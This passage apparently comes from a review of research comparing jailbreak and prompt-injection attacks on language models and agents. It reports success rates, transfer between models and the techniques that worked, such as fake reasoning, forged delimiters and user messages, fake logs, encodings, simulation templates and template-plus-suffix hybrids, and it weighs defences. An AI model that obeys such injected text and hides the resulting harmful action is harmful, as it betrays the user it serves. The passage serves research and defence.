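| Llama 2 13B | 0.5% | 0.6% | 15.0% | 28.0% |
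| Llama 2 70B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 7.5% | 36.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 7.0% | 28.4% | 58.0% | 79.5% |
| Qwen 14B | 9.5% | 31.5% | 51.5% | 83.5% |

GCG had the highest success rate on every model, but it could use the weights and optimised a new suffix for each request, while the human-written templates were the same for every request and model. PAIR, in which a language model revises its own prompts, is a fairer comparison, and it did far better than the templates. The table therefore shows that a tailored search beat ready-made jailbreaks on models of that period, but it doesn't measure what a skilled person could do.

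### Automated search and human attackers in 2025

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) used both skilled people and programs to attack 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of these defences had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. The researchers adapted their attacks to each defence and raised the success rate above 90% for most of the 12.

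Nasr and colleagues compared an automated search with human attackers on 29 prompt-injection scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of them and the human attackers in all 29. Both sides used prompt attacks, so the result doesn't show that wording works better than token search. In the automated search, a language model proposed readable text, another model scored the results, and an evolutionary algorithm chose which attempts to build on. The attempts included fake system logs, other languages, misspellings and encodings such as Base64. Nasr and colleagues noticed no completely new strategy.

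The human score also benefits from the number of people who took part. It counts a scenario as broken if any participant succeeded. Up to about 500 people tried each scenario, while the program had a single run of up to 800 queries. Only three participants attempted all 29 scenarios. The best succeeded in 75%, slightly more than the program, and the other two did worse than the program.

The team tested GCG against only one defence, RPO, which itself uses a gradient search to find a protective prompt. GCG succeeded 96% of the time, and a language model trained by reinforcement learning to write attacks succeeded 98% of the time. This is the study's only direct comparison of token search with attacks based on wording. The team still considers gradient attacks unreliable and generally recommends searching over text.

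Attacks on Meta-SecAlign show that an attacker may have little need for gradients. The optimisers in *Claudini* used the model's weights to make it print one word. Nasr and colleagues searched for readable attack text without using the weights, and made the model carry out the attacker's task in 96% of the cases they tried, usually within a few dozen queries. The benchmark's standard injection text succeeded in only 5%.

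Readable attacks were also hard to filter. Many of the successful texts resembled office notes that presented the attacker's task as a routine step, such as logging a request. With Gemini 2.5 Pro as the agent, the search still succeeded in 71% of cases against PIGuard, the most resistant detector. PIGuard also cut the share of legitimate tasks that the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

### The 2026 prompt injection competition

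*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports a later public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models from 2025. Most were commercial models, which outsiders cannot attack using gradients. Each participant controlled one piece of outside data, such as an email or a code comment. In 32 of the 41 scenarios, the participant's text had to make the agent take a harmful action and keep its final reply from revealing that action. In the other nine, the judges checked only the action or only the reply.

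The participants succeeded 8,648 times, or in about 3% of attempts. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates include a lot of trial and error, so they can't be compared with GCG's. The conditions also favored the participants, who could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger.

The successful techniques relied on wording and format. Inserting fake reasoning, as if the agent had already decided to act, had the highest success rate. Fake delimiters and fake user messages also worked well, which fits Ye and colleagues' finding that models judge who is speaking partly by style. One template presented the whole situation as a simulation with a control panel. With small changes, it worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

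Dziemian and colleagues then reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models to measure transfer:

| Model on which the attack first succeeded | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | – | 44% to 81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | over 10% | 12% to 69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and Grok 4 | 1% to 5% | over 10% |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) to 64% |

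Attacks that beat a resistant model usually worked on weaker ones, but the reverse was rare. (Only 44 attacks in the set had beaten Opus, and participants could reuse a successful idea on several models, which may have inflated the rates.)

Prompt attacks may have an advantage over token attacks partly because people can develop them directly on the strongest models, while a gradient search has to start from a model with public weights. Hofer and colleagues' optimised strings, built on a small Qwen model, failed on GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but readable attacks that had succeeded against a much larger Qwen model did just as badly on Claude. Suffixes built on the resistant Llama 3.2 also transferred better to Qwen 2.5 than suffixes built on Qwen 2.5 did to Llama 3.2.

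Wording probably also affects how well an attack transfers. When Zhu and colleagues built readable and unreadable suffixes on the same Vicuna model, the readable ones transferred much better.

### Joining a template to a suffix

An attacker can combine the two methods. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024) put the request into a hand-written template and then searched for a suffix to add. Suppose the chatbot that refuses poems starts its reply with "Sure" with a probability of 0.001, and a template raises this to 0.05. The template has then cut the loss on that token from 6.9 to 3.0 before the search begins, and the search only has to reduce what remains.

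Ben-Tov and colleagues tested a related hybrid by starting GCG from a hand-written jailbreak instead of a row of exclamation marks. The resulting suffixes usually worked on more requests than ordinary GCG suffixes did. The hand-written jailbreak already had a strong influence on the token positions just before the reply when the search began, which may be why it helped.

Geh and colleagues tried another combination, applying odd splits to AutoDAN's readable prompts, with mixed results. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) gives a reason why combining techniques can help. A model may resist each technique separately, but its safety training may not have covered the combination.

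### One problem or several?

Nasr and colleagues argue that jailbreaks and prompt injections are instances of the same problem that researchers have studied for a decade in image classifiers. In both fields, an attacker searches for an input that makes a model fail, and a defence that stops known inputs may not stop new ones. Attacks that combine token and prompt methods support this view, as does the finding that suffixes and role-plays leave similar traces inside a model. If a defender blocks only one method, the attacker can also switch to the other.

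The argument for separate defences is that the most effective fixes tend to be specific to one kind of attack. Encoding user text correctly stops forged control tokens but not a persuasive lie. A perplexity filter blocks gibberish but lets role-play through. Ben-Tov and colleagues weakened the strongest 1% of the attention links from the user's message to the last positions before the reply. This reduced the success rate of a set of GCG attacks on Gemma 2 from 60% to 9% and lowered scores on ordinary benchmarks by about two points or less. They didn't test whether it stops hand-written jailbreaks, which rely less on those links. Kirch and colleagues' probes did poorly on unfamiliar attack methods, which is another reason to doubt that one detector could cover everything.

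Both arguments have merit, but the choice of defence for an agent depends more on the attacker's goal than on the method. In indirect prompt injection, the attacker and the user are different people, so a system can plan its actions from the user's request before it reads any untrusted text. An email can't add a step to that plan, whether it contains optimised gibberish or a plainly worded request. Nasr and colleagues left such systems out of their tests because the attacks were bound to fail in most of the scenarios. Dziemian and colleagues also call for defences that keep untrusted text from controlling what an agent does.

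An agent that fixes its plan in advance can't handle a request such as "do whatever the email asks". Planted text can still distort a summary without adding any action. Fixing the plan also does nothing against jailbreaks, because there the attacker is the user whose request the system is planning from.
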